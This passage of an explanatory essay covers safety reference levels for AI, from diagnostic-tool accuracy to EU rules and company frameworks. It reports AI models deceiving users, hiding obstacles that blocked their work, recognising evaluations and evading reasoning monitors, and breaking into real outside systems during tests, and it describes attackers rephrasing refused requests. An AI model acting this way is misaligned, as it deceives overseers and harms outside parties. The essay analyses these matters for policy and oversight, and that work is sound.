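| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% right | 36% right, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% right | 47% right |

With scores like these, "as good as a clinician" is a weak requirement. A product that got 40% of the hard cases right would beat the physicians but be less than half as accurate as an existing system. As with self-driving cars, a regulator could treat the human level as a minimum and compare new products with the best system in use. The regulator would also need separate limits for dangerous mistakes, because a good average can hide them.

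More accurate systems are also harder to evaluate. In the IDx-DR trial, three readers decided who had the disease. If 5% of the patients such readers called diseased didn't have the disease, a perfect system would disagree about those patients and score only 95% on the group. To measure performance above that level, developers need a reference standard that doesn't rely on the same judgement, such as a biopsy or what happens to the patient over the following year.

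Microsoft's results are good evidence of diagnostic skill, but they don't show that patients would do better. The simulation took its answers and test results from written cases. Real patients forget symptoms, leave before a scan or have nothing seriously wrong with them, and unnecessary tests cause delay and sometimes injury. A generalist in a hospital can also ask a specialist for help. Scores can fall when ordinary staff collect the data, as IDx-DR's did, from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in clinics.

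To benefit the patient, a correct diagnosis also has to change the treatment. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right for 33 more patients in every 100 than the physicians. If doctors using it followed its advice in half of all disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, the gain would fall to about 16 patients. If the better diagnosis led to better treatment in time for half of these, 8 patients in 100 would benefit. Both fractions are guesses, but 8 in 100 would still be a large improvement.

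A hospital could replace the guesses with measurements. It could first run the system on its own patients without showing staff the output, to check that it is as accurate as in the simulation. It could then give the system to randomly chosen emergency teams and compare deaths, return visits and unnecessary tests among their patients with those among other teams' patients. If the developer updated the system halfway through, the hospital would have to analyse the two versions separately and might need twice as many patients.

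## Can a general-purpose model be held to a reference level?

A hospital can test a diagnostic system because everyone agrees what the system is for. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude writes software, explains tax forms and advises on rashes, and nobody has found one level of safety that suits all these uses. Developers and lawmakers instead use separate thresholds for a few very severe harms, and the developer usually sets them.

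### Why one level doesn't work

The eye tool's limit has a fixed denominator, the patients who have the disease, but a general-purpose model has no fixed denominator. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent for recipes but alarming for drug doses. The overall error rate also changes whenever customers find a new use for the model, even if the model stays the same.

The worst harms are too rare to count, so developers can only test for earlier steps toward them, such as whether the model gives useful help to someone in a laboratory.

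People may also misuse a model on purpose. An attacker who gets a refusal will rephrase the request, whereas an eye disease doesn't adapt to the eye tool. If a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who succeeds can then publish the wording for others to copy. A low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

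### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and marginal risk

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these limit the harm itself and make it harder for a company to decide after the test that the risk was acceptable.

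However, estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the basis for release decisions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would breach it, and basing decisions mainly on those capabilities. They would use training-compute thresholds, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, only to identify models that need a closer look.

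In a hypothetical example, a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. Analysts believe that ten groups a year seriously try to cause one, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The existing risk is therefore about 1 in 10,000 a year. A model that doubles every group's chance would add about another 1 in 10,000, which is the limit, so the capability threshold is a doubling of a group's chance of success.

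The analysts' figures are guesses. If there are between 3 and 30 groups, each with a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, a model that doubles their chances adds between 3 in a million and 3 in 1,000. The limit lies within this thousandfold range.

The doubling in this example measures marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. Researchers can measure part of it in a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

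Hong and colleagues pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the epidemic example, a factor of 1.4 would add 1 in 25,000 to the annual risk, and a factor of 2.62 would add about 1 in 6,000. The trial's results are therefore consistent with a model being well under the limit or well over it. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a trial with novices doesn't show what a trained team could do.

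Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which rises with every release if the existing means include rivals' latest models. If five successive models each raised the risk by a tenth, the total increase would be 61%, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this problem in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons by suggesting a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

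### What the EU code asks of developers

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms linked to those models' capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

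Every company that signs must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also has to look for others. For each of the four, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
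2. It writes down its acceptance criteria, meaning how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies them.
3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. It applies the criteria with a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

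The safety margin allows for tests that understate what a model can do, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a higher tier begins at 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the model scores 42%. The company thinks better prompting would add 6 points and later improvements another 5. With this margin the model's score is 53%, so it belongs in the higher tier.

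The code lets the company choose the size of the margin, the tiers and the acceptable risk. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasons by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. In most cases qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, but a company that searches early and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without them if it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

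A company can skip some of this work, including the outside evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the code came out. The company must also know its design and behaviour well, and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

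- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. Minor increases that don't materially raise the risk are allowed.
- The company knows of no other difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make it materially riskier.

This shortcut resembles the FDA's comparison of a new medical device with an earlier one, called a predicate. Small losses of safety are less likely to build up here, because a model that hasn't completed the full process apparently can't become the reference for the next one. The weakest part is the condition about known differences, because a company that tests less will know of fewer. The benchmarks in the second condition measure ability, so a cheaper version of a model could match the original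 on them while deceiving users more often.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can now request information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when those aren't enough.

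Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

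A harder case followed in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers disagree about how widely the Act applies, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The code covers development before release, so a company that signed it may have promised to control a risk that the law doesn't cover.

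Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. A small team can find flaws in a company's argument, but it will have to rely on the company for most of the test results. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may know about tests that a company left out of its report.

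### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of capability thresholds. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose them; the board approves them | The company, with advice from an internal safety group | The company |
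| What does crossing one trigger? | Planned safeguards, and a published analysis of the remaining risk | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A review of the safety case before release, and stronger protection against theft |
| May the company do less if rivals do? | It keeps its own planned safeguards, but follows its stricter advice to the industry only in some situations | Yes, under published conditions | It leaves room to, by treating some safeguards as advice to the whole industry |

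Even a carefully worded threshold can be hard to apply. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research helps to double the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If models would normally become the equivalent of 9 times larger in a year, they would instead have to become the equivalent of 81 times larger. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

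Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

How the companies' policies account for rivals matters more than how they word their thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced this with narrower promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its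 own are weaker.

Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, and lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. This could well be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. As a check, the policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its own models even when it thinks they add little to the total risk.

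OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. This is clearer than Anthropic's arrangement, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of its least careful competitor.

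An outside body could solve this problem by setting the same level for everyone, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Anthropic also thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### State laws built on company frameworks

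American states have so far made companies' safety promises enforceable but have not replaced them with standards of their own. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

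New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish a framework, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% under the EU Act.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

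These laws stop a company from advertising a strict framework and quietly ignoring it, but they also give its lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own rules, the audits will have the same gap as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic already commissions roughly yearly reviews of this kind, which examine procedure, not results. An auditor who also repeated some of the tests and questioned where the thresholds are set would provide much better evidence.

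### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

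This is good evidence that a company's own reference level can stop a valuable product. No law set the standard, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model. The case also shows a gap in capability thresholds. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behavior, not its capabilities, so a framework that covers only dangerous capabilities could have allowed the release.

It's much weaker evidence that the level was right. OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and the news reports don't show how far the model fell short or how bad a result OpenAI would have accepted.

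GPT-6.2 Astra and a model called Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Matching an older model shows that behaviour hasn't become much worse, but it doesn't show that the older model behaved well enough.

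### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI also reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized evaluations (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its good alignment scores harder to interpret.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 4% of situations when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects half of the tests, its measured rate of bad behaviour is 2%. If the next version detects three-quarters of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, although nothing has improved for users. A company with a limit of 1.5% would reject the old version and release the new one.

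Models could distinguish tests from real use to some extent well before 2026. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort transcripts into the two groups. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not act on it, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they weren't.

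Mistaking a real situation for a test can be worse than the reverse. In several of Anthropic's incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model may therefore act recklessly in a real situation it takes for a test, and a developer can't rely on the model's suspicion that it is being tested to keep it well behaved.

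The EU code requires companies to minimise the risk that models deceive their evaluators, including by deliberately underperforming, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model won't do this. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by using records of actual work. They can also compare the rate of bad behaviour in tests with the rate that monitoring finds in ordinary use. If the model misbehaves in 1% of tests and 4% of similar real tasks, the company should base its decision on the 4%. Developers can make this comparison only after some people have started using the model, which is a good reason to begin with a small release.

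### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

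Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability for every word that might come next. If the words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as unsure as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction. (Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, so a fair comparison needs a common unit, such as the letter.)

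Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, gives a precise number and doesn't require anybody to attempt something dangerous. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

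All three objections seem right. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they achieve when given software tools and several hours. A company could also train a model to predict the test passages badly without removing its other skills. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research while its perplexity stays the same or gets worse, so a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent those gains.

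Perplexity is also a strange measure of distance from human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do a day's work as a programmer, so the companies would have to choose each limit on other grounds.

Perplexity could still serve as an early alarm, much as Koessler and colleagues would use training computation. A model that crossed the agreed figure would have to be tested on hacking, biology and deception before its developer trained it further. The safeguards would be judged adequate or not on the results of those tests, not on the perplexity score.

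The shared limit is the more valuable part of OpenAI's proposal. If every leading company had to stop at the same point, none could cite a rival's release as a reason to relax its own safeguards. But each would need to trust the others' figures, and so far the companies measure themselves. An outside body could test the models on passages that none of the companies had seen. It would also need to inspect the models they use internally, since a company could exceed the limit without releasing anything.
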